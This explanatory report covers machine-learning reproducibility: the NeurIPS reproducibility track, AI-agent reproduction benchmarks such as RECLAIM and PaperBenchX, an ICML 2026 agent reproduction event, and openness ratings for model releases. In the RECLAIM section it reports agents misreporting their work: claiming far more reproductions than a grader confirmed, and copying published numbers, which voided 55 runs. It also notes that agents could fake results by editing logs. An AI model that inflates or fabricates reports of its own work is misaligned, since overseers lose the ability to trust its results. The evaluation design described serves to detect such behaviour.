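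The organisers have since tried to make reproduction work count for more in a researcher's career. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the steps they took. The early reports appeared in *ReScience C*, and in 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal in the field. The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton University in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

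Authors first submit their study to TMLR, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. TMLR does not require novelty, which suits a study that repeats earlier work. It can attach a Reproducibility Certification to a paper it accepts. Certified papers then go to the challenge's committee, which mainly checks that they fit the track. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the studies remain TMLR publications and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. The call recommends sharing code and archiving it with Software Heritage, but does not require code.

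The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December 2026. The audit by Iversen and colleagues won the Best Paper Award. Most of the other papers re-examine a single method. Two teams independently chose the same paper on interpreting a type of neural network, and two others chose the same method for making recommendations fairer. Such pairs are useful because a failure by both teams is much harder to blame on one team's mistake.

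*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* by Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch was one of the two runners-up. Min-p is a rule for choosing a language model's next token. It excludes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token's probability is 0.6, the model can pick only tokens with a probability of at least 0.06. The original paper, which ICLR had selected for a talk in 2025, claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text than older rules.

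Schaeffer's team found omitted data and incorrect statistical tests in the original study of human preferences. On benchmarks, min-p did not beat older sampling rules when each rule was tuned over the same number of settings. Unequal tuning is an easy mistake to make, and it favors the method with more settings because each one is another chance at a lucky score. An audit that only compared the paper with its code could have missed this problem.

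### Who gets credit for checking

Sixteen papers are few compared with the 12,026 that Coakley's five conferences published in 2024 alone. They are also fewer than the 84 reports that reviewers assessed in 2019, although all 16 passed a journal's review. There are so few mainly because researchers gain little from reproductions. As NeurIPS acknowledges, a reproduction does not introduce a new architecture or beat the best known score, and the field mostly rewards novelty.

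Much of the labour therefore comes from students, who earn course credit and learn a great deal. But courses last a few months and have little computing power, so students will choose papers with working code and small models, and the papers that most need checking are often the least suitable for a course. Certification may attract more experienced researchers. A May 2026 digest from TMLR (2026) lists a certified study of planning with AI models of the physical world, co-written by Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers.

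Schaeffer, Kazdan, Denisov-Blanch and others argued in a 2025 position paper that machine learning conferences should set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, because peer review sometimes lets through misleading or faulty papers and conferences have no reliable way of correcting them. Critics currently have to publish elsewhere, where fewer of the original paper's readers will see the correction.

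There is a strong case for making corrections more visible because, as Pineau and colleagues observe, it takes much less evidence to publish a new positive finding than to overturn an old one. But a track that accepts only refutations would encourage people to look for failures and to stop checking once they had found one. Critics also make mistakes. At an ICML 2026 reproduction event, the organisers withdrew a claim against a paper because units of time had been mixed up in the reproduction.

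The new NeurIPS track avoids part of this problem by accepting successful reproductions as well as failed ones. It is less suitable for a critic who has a good argument against a paper's reasoning but has not reproduced anything, because submissions must focus on reproducibility. A conference could cover both cases by judging critiques on their evidence, whether or not they support the paper, and inviting the original authors to reply before publication.

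Conferences also need to avoid penalizing authors for sharing code. AuditOwl could flag discrepancies only in the 87 papers with code, so it flagged none in the other 13. If reviewers started to count discrepancies against a paper, withholding code would be the safest choice for authors. Conferences should treat missing code as a finding, and give authors who share code a chance to fix any discrepancies an audit identifies.

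## Reproducing papers with AI agents

An AI agent can attempt to reproduce a paper for a few dollars, so agents can check far more papers than volunteers and students. The agent's language model writes a command, a program called the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. To reproduce a result, the agent has to find the experiment behind it, fetch the code and data, repair whatever no longer installs, run the experiment and compare the new result with the published one. This goes further than the AuditOwl pipeline of Iversen and colleagues, which traces results to code without repeating the experiments.

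An agent's own report is poor evidence that it reproduced a paper, because the agent can report success after running the wrong experiment or printing a result that came with the paper's code. Graders therefore check the commands, logs and output files, and some rerun the agent's program from the start. Most graders are now language models, because one attempt can involve hundreds of commands.

### Two early benchmarks

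Researchers at Princeton University released CORE-Bench in September 2024. It has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, all with public code that was known to work. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, work out which commands to run and answer questions about the output. At first, the best agent used GPT-4o and got 21 percent of these tasks right.

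In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 percent with the creators' scaffold and 78 percent with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95 percent after the creators corrected grading mistakes. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also calls the benchmark effectively saturated.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, is harder because agents have to reimplement 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. Each paper's authors helped write its rubric, and the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent on average. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students scored 41.4 percent in 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent.

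These percentages measure average credit, not the share of papers reproduced. An agent still scores points if it implements a method correctly but never obtains the published result.

An AI judge graded PaperBench, and OpenAI compared its marks with people's using the F1 score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of items the judge passed that people also passed, and *R* is the share of items people passed that the judge also passed. The judge's F1 was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

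### RECLAIM: one result from each of 100 papers

In both benchmarks, the organisers decide how much code the agent gets, so neither can measure how much authors' choices about what to release matter. Salunkhe and colleagues at the University of Illinois designed RECLAIM to measure this with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. An AI classifier first recorded what authors had released for each of 1,000 sampled papers, and people then checked the papers selected for the benchmark. Files behind a payment, a sign-up form or a permission request counted as unavailable.

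Before any agent started, the team chose one result to reproduce from each paper, using the experiment that needs the fewest resources and still supports the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, the target is an accuracy of 79.42 percent on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The agent gets the paper's source text, any supplement, links to the released files and the target number. It has to work out from the paper which configuration produces that number.

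The agent also gets 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 GPU, depending on how much computation the team thinks the experiment needs. The team could take only 20 of its 100 compute estimates directly from the papers and had to work out the rest.

Four models tried every paper once, using the same simple scaffold. The table shows the share of papers that each reproduced.

| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
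|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| No code | 33 | 12% | 15% | 6% | 6% |

All four models did worst without code. For DeepSeek's model, the gap between 41 and 12 percent is probably not due to chance, but the gap between 41 and 27 percent could easily be. The other three models did about as well without weights as with them. When code and data are public, retraining the model may therefore be a smaller obstacle than one would expect, at least for experiments that need no more than a few days on one GPU.

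The three groups are nearly equal in size by design, but NeurIPS papers are not spread so evenly. Of the 687 papers that the classifier fully verified, 33 percent came with code, data and weights, 44 percent lacked weights and 13 percent lacked code. The rest had blocked files or no experiments. With those weights, DeepSeek's overall rate would be

(0.33 × 41 + 0.44 × 27 + 0.13 × 12) / 0.90 ≈ 30 percent

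The rate for all NeurIPS papers with experiments is probably lower, because the team excluded experiments that need more than 96 GPU-hours and, among the rest, favoured those that needed less compute.

Raff did much better without authors' code, reimplementing 162 of 255 papers, but some of those attempts took years. A RECLAIM run cost $12 on average.

### How RECLAIM grades a run

Claude Sonnet 5 grades each run from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and 6 or 7 as a partial result. The grader is instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified. It traces each number to the command that produced it, compares the experiment with the fixed target, and can recompute a score from saved outputs. If it finds a serious breach of integrity, such as a number copied from the paper, the scoring program sets the score to zero, which happened in 55 runs.

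This is necessary because the agents' own verdicts are unreliable. Agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer than the grader confirmed, 19 compared with 27.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that had started, without seeing the AI's scores. The AI's verdicts on whether a run reproduced its target agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. If the graders confirmed about as many runs as the AI did, they rejected about 13 of its 73 confirmations and confirmed about 13 runs that it had rejected. These errors would largely cancel in the overall rate, but they make the verdict on any single paper much less certain. Only one person graded each run, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

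The grader reads the logs but never repeats the experiment. An agent can edit those logs, and the team added no check for such edits. An agent could therefore pass with faked results if its logs were consistent.

### Why the runs failed

Another language model read the transcripts and gave each run one main label.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
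| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The first row is one short of the 73 confirmed reproductions because this model filed one of them under the wrong released file.

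The agents' most common mistake was implementing a whole method without testing any part of it against the paper, for instance by first reproducing a baseline's score. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in successful runs, the agents made such checks before using GPU time on a rebuilt component. The two stronger models made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones.

Agents using stronger models measured the wrong file at least as often as those using weaker ones. The agent was not always at fault, because for seven papers the released model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper.

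Some of the software failures happened because the team's computers used ARM processors, and many packages come ready-built only for the more common x86 processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem and in one case compiled the missing package from source. In another case it wrote a substitute without validating it, and the grader disqualified the run.

A typical failed run used only 29 percent of its GPU allowance. Over all runs, the agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available. The experiments that needed the most computation fared worst. The 48 runs on the 12 papers with a 96-hour allowance used 6.2 percent of their time and produced one reproduction. Larger allowances would have made little difference to agents that stopped so early. Time can still matter when the limit is tight. In *NatureBench*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents four hours to beat published results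 in the natural sciences without seeing the original methods, and attributed 24.4 percent of failures to a lack of time or computation.

Stronger models made more progress on reproductions but did not complete them much more often. On papers without weights, DeepSeek's model reached at least a partial result in 22 of 33 attempts, including 9 full reproductions. MiniMax's model reached at least a partial result in 9 attempts, including 5 full reproductions.

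The runs cost $4,835 in total, mostly for GPU time, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. The cost per confirmed reproduction varied less between models than the success rate did. It was about $50 for DeepSeek and $61 for MiniMax, although a MiniMax run cost less than half as much as a DeepSeek run. These figures exclude the cost of grading and of having people check the tasks.

### What stronger agents can do

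Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models as agents because of their cost, so RECLAIM's rates do not show what the strongest agents can do. The rates may also understate what the four tested models can do, because the scaffold gave no model-specific help and MiniMax-M2.7 ran in a compressed 4-bit version. On CORE-Bench, a different scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 78 percent.

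UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) tests stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, so it is not a direct replacement for RECLAIM. Agents must use each field's own simulation software, and a simulation can run to the end and still describe the wrong physical system.

Each task has a rubric, typically with about 38 criteria, and the task score is

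*R* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the mark for one criterion, between 0 and 1, and *wᵢ* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if *R* is above 0.9. The best of ten agents passed that threshold on 13 tasks, or 14 percent. Average scores ranged from 27.5 to 59.1 percent, so the agents did a good part of the work on many tasks that they failed.

Different agents succeeded on different tasks. Of the 93 tasks, 22 were fully reproduced by at least one of the ten agents, so someone who ran several agents and could recognise a good answer would do better than with the best agent alone.

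The grading is stricter than RECLAIM's in that only results from a clean rerun count. After the agent finishes, the evaluators delete all its results, restore its program in a fresh environment without internet access, and run a single script. An agent therefore can't pass by editing a log or by relying on a file left elsewhere in the original environment. But GPT-5.6-sol, one of the ten agents, also grades the criteria that require scientific judgement. Using a grader from another developer would address concerns about favouritism.

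Together, the tests suggest that frontier agents can reliably rerun working code, as in CORE-Bench, but still often fail to rebuild an experiment from a description. They don't measure the current success rate of the strongest models on ordinary machine learning papers. Running those models on RECLAIM, whose tasks and grading rubric are public, could provide that measurement.

### Reproducing ICML 2026 in 19 days

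In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv tried a much larger effort, inviting the public to use coding agents to reproduce the papers accepted by that year's ICML. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) gives the dates as 15 July to 2 August and lists $4,000 in prizes, including one for the best negative result. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 applicants would each get $20 of GPU credit. The credit comes to about $7 for each paper the participants examined, though they could also pay for their own computing.

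Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026) reports that 1,221 participants using AI agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Each agent published its commands, outputs and conclusions in a logbook, and an AI judge gave a verdict on every claim.

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
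| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

The 23 percent is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong, because even a low rate of mistaken verdicts could produce it. Each paper received about three logbooks on average, and the leading participants' logbooks covered about five claims each, which makes roughly 15 verdicts per paper. If 2 percent of the verdicts on true claims were wrongly negative, and these mistakes were independent, a paper with only true claims would still have a 26 percent chance of at least one negative verdict (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The 2 percent is an invented rate used for illustration.

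Some of the errors were real. In one paper, padding tokens distorted the evaluation. Programs process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with meaningless tokens so that all have the same length. The scoring code should ignore these tokens. Suppose a batch has 600 real tokens and 400 padding tokens, and a model predicts 70 percent of the real ones correctly. If the code also counts every padding token as correct, the reported accuracy is 82 percent. Anyone who reruns the code will get 82 percent too, so a check that only compares the rerun with the paper would count the result as reproduced. To find the error, a person or agent has to read the scoring code or calculate the score separately.

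Other confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code. Abid reports that some of the authors the organisers contacted had begun making corrections.

When the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, some turned out to be wrong. A faulty reproduction can run without producing an error message. For example, if a program reads a delay of 5 milliseconds as 5 seconds, it simulates a delay a thousand times longer than the one in the paper, and its output may clearly contradict the paper. The AI judge reads the evidence in the logbook, so an otherwise clean experiment with the wrong units can look convincing.

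The organisers had good reason to recheck. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, counted the published verdicts again and found 405 claims that the same judge had both verified and falsified. In one case, a corollary covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 with 60 network widths and found that the corollary failed. Another team tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 with three widths and found that it held. That team also found a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion.

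The scoring rules gave two points for either verifying or falsifying a claim, which was sensible because participants had no reason to prefer one verdict to the other. A reduced test earned one point, but reporting that the evidence was inconclusive earned none.

### Separating three causes of failure

When an agent fails to reproduce the published number, the paper may be wrong, the release may be incomplete, or the agent's attempt may have been weak. The organisers' checks before the test determine how well anyone can tell these causes apart.

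| Test | What the organisers established first | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | The released code runs and gives known results | A weak attempt |
| PaperBenchX | An expert's program reproduces the result in the same environment | A weak attempt, or an unclear task description |
| PaperBench | The authors agree on what a good reimplementation contains | A weak attempt, or a detail missing from the paper |
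| RECLAIM | The listed files are accessible | A weak attempt, a wrong paper, or a release with subtler gaps |
| ICML 2026 event | Nothing | Any of the three |

An expert's successful run is the best way to show that a task is possible, but it takes a lot of expert time. UniPat AI spent more than 1,000 hours of expert work on its tasks, or about ten hours each. A benchmark made only of results that experts have reproduced can also measure agents, but it can't show that a paper is wrong.

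RECLAIM has no such reference runs. In 76 runs, the agent carried out a faithful experiment but its result fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these misses come from the agent's mistakes, variation between seeds or hardware, or errors in the papers. Repeating the runs with several seeds and different agents would settle some of these cases.

RECLAIM compares papers that have code with different papers that don't, and those without code may also have more complicated methods or worse descriptions. Giving agents the same papers with and without the code would be a cleaner test. AutoExperiment, another benchmark, does something close to this by removing up to five functions from the working code of four papers. Training data could also distort RECLAIM's comparison. All four models are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released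 code, which would raise their success rates only where code exists.

At present, a single failure by an agent to reproduce a paper is only weak evidence against it. If 90 of 100 papers with code, data and weights are sound, and an agent reproduces 41 of the sound ones and none of the others, then 49 of its 59 failures are on sound papers. A reader who was 90 percent sure of a result before the failure should still be about 83 percent sure.

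A successful reproduction deserves more weight, provided that the agent ran the experiment itself. It shows that the release is sufficient to reproduce the tested result, but the method may still be wrong, as it was in the case of the padding error.

### Preparing a release that agents can check

Authors should first provide a script for each main result that computes the paper's number from the released files. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' own main program, compared with 160 of 299 labelled failures. Part of that difference may be because papers that are easier to reproduce have better scripts, but a script also makes clear which experiment the authors meant.

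The script's settings have to match those in the paper, the model card and the configuration file. An agent that finds two different temperatures or image sizes has to guess which is right. The authors probably know which one they used and can correct the other in a minute.

Numbers from the middle of the experiment are easy to add and would help with RECLAIM's most common mistake. For a new training method, these could be the size of the dataset after filtering, the number of parameters, the baseline's score and the loss after the first 100 updates. An agent or a person can then check each part before starting a long run. Authors should keep saved results in a separate, clearly labelled folder, so that a script can't print an old number in place of a new one.

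Agents also need files they can download without filling in a form or waiting for approval. If the data are private, a small public sample at least lets them test the code. A container, which packages a program with everything it needs, saves agents much of the installation work. Stating which processor type the authors used, and which packages have to be compiled for other types, also helps.

Authors should report a tolerance for each result and the compute it requires, including the GPU model and hours. They should also describe the smallest experiment that still supports the claim, because most people and agents will not repeat the largest one. For a theoretical claim, they should state exactly which values it covers, including the endpoints, and how long a simulation has to run before the effect appears.

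*Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the ICML agents, requires an agent to label a reduced experiment as a "toy", explain what prevented a full one, and publish its scripts, logs and outputs with the verdict. This rule is useful for anyone who publishes a reproduction attempt. The guide also lets agents substitute a similar open model for a closed one when the model is not the paper's own contribution. Authors who rely on a closed model can prepare for this by also reporting their result with an open model. Otherwise, a checker who gets a different number won't know whether the substitution caused it.

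Before publication, authors can give their release to an agent on a clean machine, with only the paper to help it. If the agent gets stuck, its log shows where. Authors can also find files that exist only on their own computers by deleting the agent's outputs and rerunning its final script without internet access, as the PaperBenchX evaluators do. At RECLAIM's average of $12 a run, several attempts would cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

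## Rating and comparing how open a release is

An engineer or an agent can find out what a release lacks by trying to use it, but most people choosing a model look for a rating instead. Some ratings are pass or fail, based on a set of conditions, and others are based on a points total. Ratings of the same model can differ widely because they measure different things.

### Conditions a release must meet

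*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is how many parts of a release are available, and openness is whether the licences let anyone use, change and share those parts. The framework has 17 components in three classes, and each class includes everything in the classes listed above it.

| Class | Required components |
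|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card (a summary of the training data) |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training, running and evaluating the model; evaluation data; supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | Training datasets, preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper |

If a developer puts a restrictive licence on the weights, the release gets no class, however much else it contains. Training datasets have to be available, but they can have any licence or none, so a model trained on ordinary web pages can still reach Class I.

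Developers classify their own models by entering each component's licence in an online tool, which works out the class. Anyone who disagrees can file a dispute. The written rules are stricter than the list of components suggests, because they require the final optimizer state as well as the final weights. Class I also requires the logs and the optimizer states from key intermediate stages. K2 Horizon's developers do not list optimizer state among their artifacts, so on a strict reading their release would get no class.

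The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for processing the data and training the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Developers do not have to release the data itself (BigDATAwire, 2024), but they must describe all of it, including what they cannot share, and list where to get the parts that are public or for sale.

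The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four kinds: open, public, obtainable (possibly for a fee) and unshareable. Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on, "must be shared". This goes further than the definition's own text, which requires only a listing for such data, so a developer could reasonably read the rule either way.

Nobody certifies that a system meets the Open Source AI Definition. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two LLM360 models met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The Open Source Initiative describes these results as part of a learning process and says it will not review individual systems.

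The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's requirements, but not from this one. In the European Commission's template from July 2025, developers name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most text (the top 10 percent for a large company). Developers fill in the template themselves, and nobody scores the summaries.

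The summary is more useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer scraped its site than to someone rebuilding the model. For example, the template gives the amount of text only in bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 would fall into the same band as a model trained on a thousandth of its data.

### Indices that add up points

The European Open Source AI Index covers models that their developers present as open. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands founded it. They argue that the AI Act treats open systems differently without defining openness, which gives developers an incentive to exaggerate how open their systems are.

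Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a copy of the index's instructions, lists 14 items covering data, model weights, code, documents, access and licences, with separate items for the base model and the finished model that people use. Editors and volunteers grade each item as open, partial or closed, and add a link as evidence. The instructions don't specify how much each item counts or set a pass mark.

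Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index treats the data as disclosed if a release includes any one of the four. Blankvoort therefore advises anyone who relies on an "open-data" model to check whether its data is open enough for their purpose. For example, a list of sources may be enough for a copyright lawyer, but it is not enough to retrain a model.

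*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies instead of models. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, from data and computing power to usage policies and effects on the economy. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that wrote reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a company's score partly reflects how much work it put into reporting.

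The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the indicators had also changed. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. Twenty of the indicators concern training data, but most of these cover the disclosure of facts about it, such as how the company acquired it or which languages it contains. Only one covers outsiders' access to the data. A company can therefore score very well without releasing what another team would need to retrain its model.

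Artificial Analysis, which runs a well-known ranking of model intelligence, also publishes the *Openness Index*. The index awards up to 18 points: 6 for access to the model and its licence, 6 for data, and 6 for methods and code. The total is then converted to a scale of 100. A model with downloadable weights and an unrestricted licence gets 6 points, or 33 out of 100, even if its developer discloses nothing about the training. Artificial Analysis (2025) does not treat a high score as the right goal for everyone, and gives competition, safety and legal compliance as possible reasons for withholding information.

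### Three releases on six scales

The table compares Olmo 3, which is fully open, with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, whose release omits about a fifth of the training mixture, and DeepSeek V3.2, which has open weights but undisclosed training data. Nobody issues official ratings for the first two rows, so their entries come from applying the written rules to what the developers released. Not all the indices rated the same Nemotron model, so the table names the model each one rated.

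| Scale | Olmo 3 | Nemotron | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class I, if the optimizer states are included | Class II at best | No class, because there is no data card |
| Open Source AI Definition | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| European Open Source AI Index, August 2026 | 4th of 123 | 38th (Llama Nemotron) | 74th |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Ai2 not rated | NVIDIA not rated | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 |
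| EU summary | Required, not graded | Required, not graded | Required, not graded |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 89 | 83 (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | At least 33 under the rubric |

Every scale that rates all three puts them in the same order, but the gaps between them vary widely from scale to scale. Under the Model Openness Framework, the missing data alone keeps Nemotron 3 out of Class I. Artificial Analysis deducts one point out of 18 when a developer discloses the full mixture and shares much but not all of the data. It deducts two points each from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL because their data licences require attribution. NVIDIA therefore loses twice as many points for the attribution requirement, which has no effect on a rerun, as for the text it withheld.

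Nemotron 3 is also the hardest release to judge under the OSI definition. The definition lets a developer describe data it cannot share, so missing data does not disqualify the release. NVIDIA's metadata for its GitHub code would arguably count as a list of where to obtain the files, even though they are hard to recover from it. The description of Crawl++ is a bigger problem because it lists only broad groups of datasets. The definition also requires the complete code, but the published recipe leaves out one training stage and simplifies another.

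A total score can hide the item that matters most for a rebuild, as it does for Llama Nemotron, an older model that NVIDIA made by further training one of Meta's models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama Nemotron* records that the base model's data is "nowhere disclosed or documented", but NVIDIA published its own post-training data, code and a detailed preprint. These were enough to place the model in the top third of the list. A reader may be able to repeat the post-training with these materials, but can't train the model from the beginning without the base model's data.

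Licences cause some of the sharpest disagreements. A large volunteer project released the language model BLOOM with its data and code, and the chat version, BLOOMZ, is third on the European list. White and colleagues do not count BLOOM as open at all, because its licence forbids certain uses. The OSI's volunteers thought it would probably pass if its developers changed the licence. A restriction on use matters to a company that wants to build a product, but it does not stop a researcher from repeating the training.

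IBM's results differ even more between the two indexes. It has the highest score ever recorded on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but its Granite model ranks 71st on the European index, three places above DeepSeek V3.2. IBM gives unusually full answers to questions about its conduct, which is valuable to customers and regulators. The European index puts much more weight on whether outsiders can get the material.

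### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe "the OSI definition asks for". Only the OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires a description of training data, so Mozilla's claim must rest on that definition. However, the chart is printed with the wrong list. Its ten points, such as free redistribution and no discrimination against fields of endeavour, come from the OSI's older definition of open-source software, and none of them mentions data.

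A model with an ordinary open-source licence on its weights and code could satisfy most or all of the ten points and still fail the AI definition. Half of the ten most-used models in the first edition of Mozilla's report had an OSI-approved licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this does not mean they met the AI definition.

Mozilla's chart describes the sixteen releases only as "notable", so the finding should not be generalized to all open models. Olmo 3 comes with its data mix and the code that made it, and an earlier OLMo passed the OSI's own trial. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model's weights, data and training code. Either models like these are not among the sixteen, or Mozilla tested them against something stricter than the definition. The first seems more likely, since the rest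 of the report concentrates on widely used models that compete with the best closed ones. If so, the finding is believable and still important, because it means that developers of the most popular open models do not publish what others would need to rebuild them.

### Should developers have to publish the data?

The OSI's decision to accept a description of the data has divided people who otherwise agree about openness. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes one supporter, EleutherAI head Stella Biderman, as calling the definition a necessary step. EleutherAI published the data for Pythia, so Biderman is not defending EleutherAI's own practice. White and colleagues disagree with the decision, arguing that reproducibility requires developers to release their datasets. The team behind the European index also wants datasets released, and ended its criticism of the French company Mistral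 by saying that "Europe needs AI-ready data, not more weights".

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) bases its main argument on what people need to change a model. Open-source software has to include its source code because programmers edit that code. The OSI sees training data differently because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. Volunteers who helped write the definition considered the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model. Most people who adapt a model fine-tune its existing weights, so the argument is sound for them.

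The OSI also has a legal argument for not requiring developers to publish their training data. Some countries allow developers to train on material that they may not redistribute, and privacy law protects medical records. The meaning of "public domain" varies between countries, so a developer may be confident about using a text at home but unable to promise others the same right abroad. All Things Open published a similar defence, which warns that a duty to publish could push developers into breaking copyright law and would rule out open models trained on private medical data. The OSI adds that a hospital could use a good description of a dataset to build one with the same structure from its own patients' records.

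The medical example is a convincing case for an exception. The broader claim that a duty to publish would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of openly licensed data is weaker. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training text, most of which came from web pages, and the Model Openness Framework accepts such data in its highest class. Ai2 may be taking a legal risk that a larger company would refuse, but a duty to publish doesn't itself exclude web data.

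The OSI also says that a model differs from a program, which anyone can rebuild from source, because training is hard to repeat reliably, even for the model's creators. This argument has become less persuasive because repeated runs of a stable recipe usually end with similar losses, and Gensyn has made individual updates of Open-1B match bit for bit on different chips.

A description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself when checking a result. Ai2's regenerated version of SwallowCode, for example, helped only about half as much as the original. Outsiders also can't search a description to see whether the data contains test questions, and they can't tell whether the description is complete. If the hospital in the OSI's example trains on its own patients' data and gets a worse model, it will not know whether the first developer's claim was wrong or the patients were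 different.

Neither the final Open Source Initiative definition nor an earlier draft specifies how close a recreated system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". The draft referred to recreating an equivalent system with "the same or similar data", a phrase the final version omits. Two models could have the same average score and disagree on a third of the questions, as the PolyPythias runs did.

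The compromise may also matter for only a few models. In *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, a participant asked whether anyone had found a system whose developers released the training code and the complete data-processing code but not the datasets. The later stages of K2 Horizon come close, since its developers published the programs that generate the data. Usually, though, developers either publish both the data and a full account of how they processed it, or withhold both.

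The OSI's rule is defensible as a standard for the right to use and modify a model, but the people who want the data published have the better argument when the goal is reproduction. A developer that cannot share some of its data could still offer evidence by training a second model on the public part alone and publishing the scores of both. Another team could then repeat the public run and would know what result to expect.

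### What the scales do not test

To rate a release on any of these scales, an editor, a researcher or the developer only has to confirm that a file or statement exists, without running anything. This makes rating quick. The lowest grades are informative because a missing file is a real obstacle, but the highest grades are less informative. In RECLAIM, the best of the four agents reproduced only 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and weights.

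The documents cited as evidence are sometimes the wrong ones. In the December 2025 version of the Llama Nemotron entry, the link cited for NVIDIA's model card leads to a model by another company, Nexusflow. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry rates Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, but its evidence on hardware is a 2024 paper, which can't document the computers that trained a later model. These are small errors in a public database that anyone can correct, but an editor who had tried to use the documents would have noticed them.

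The choice of items in an openness index can affect a model's rank more than the release itself does. DeepSeek V3.2 was 28th of 120 on the European Open Source AI Index's list in December 2025 and 74th of 123 in August 2026, although the model was the same. Between those dates, the index removed two of its 14 items, one for software packages and one for access through an API (a connection that lets other programs use a hosted model). Before the removal, a developer that published only weights could get full marks on four items (two for weights, one for the package and one for the API). Afterward, it could get them only on the two for weights. The editors may have changed other grades as well, but removing those items would by itself lower a weights-only model relative to one with published data.

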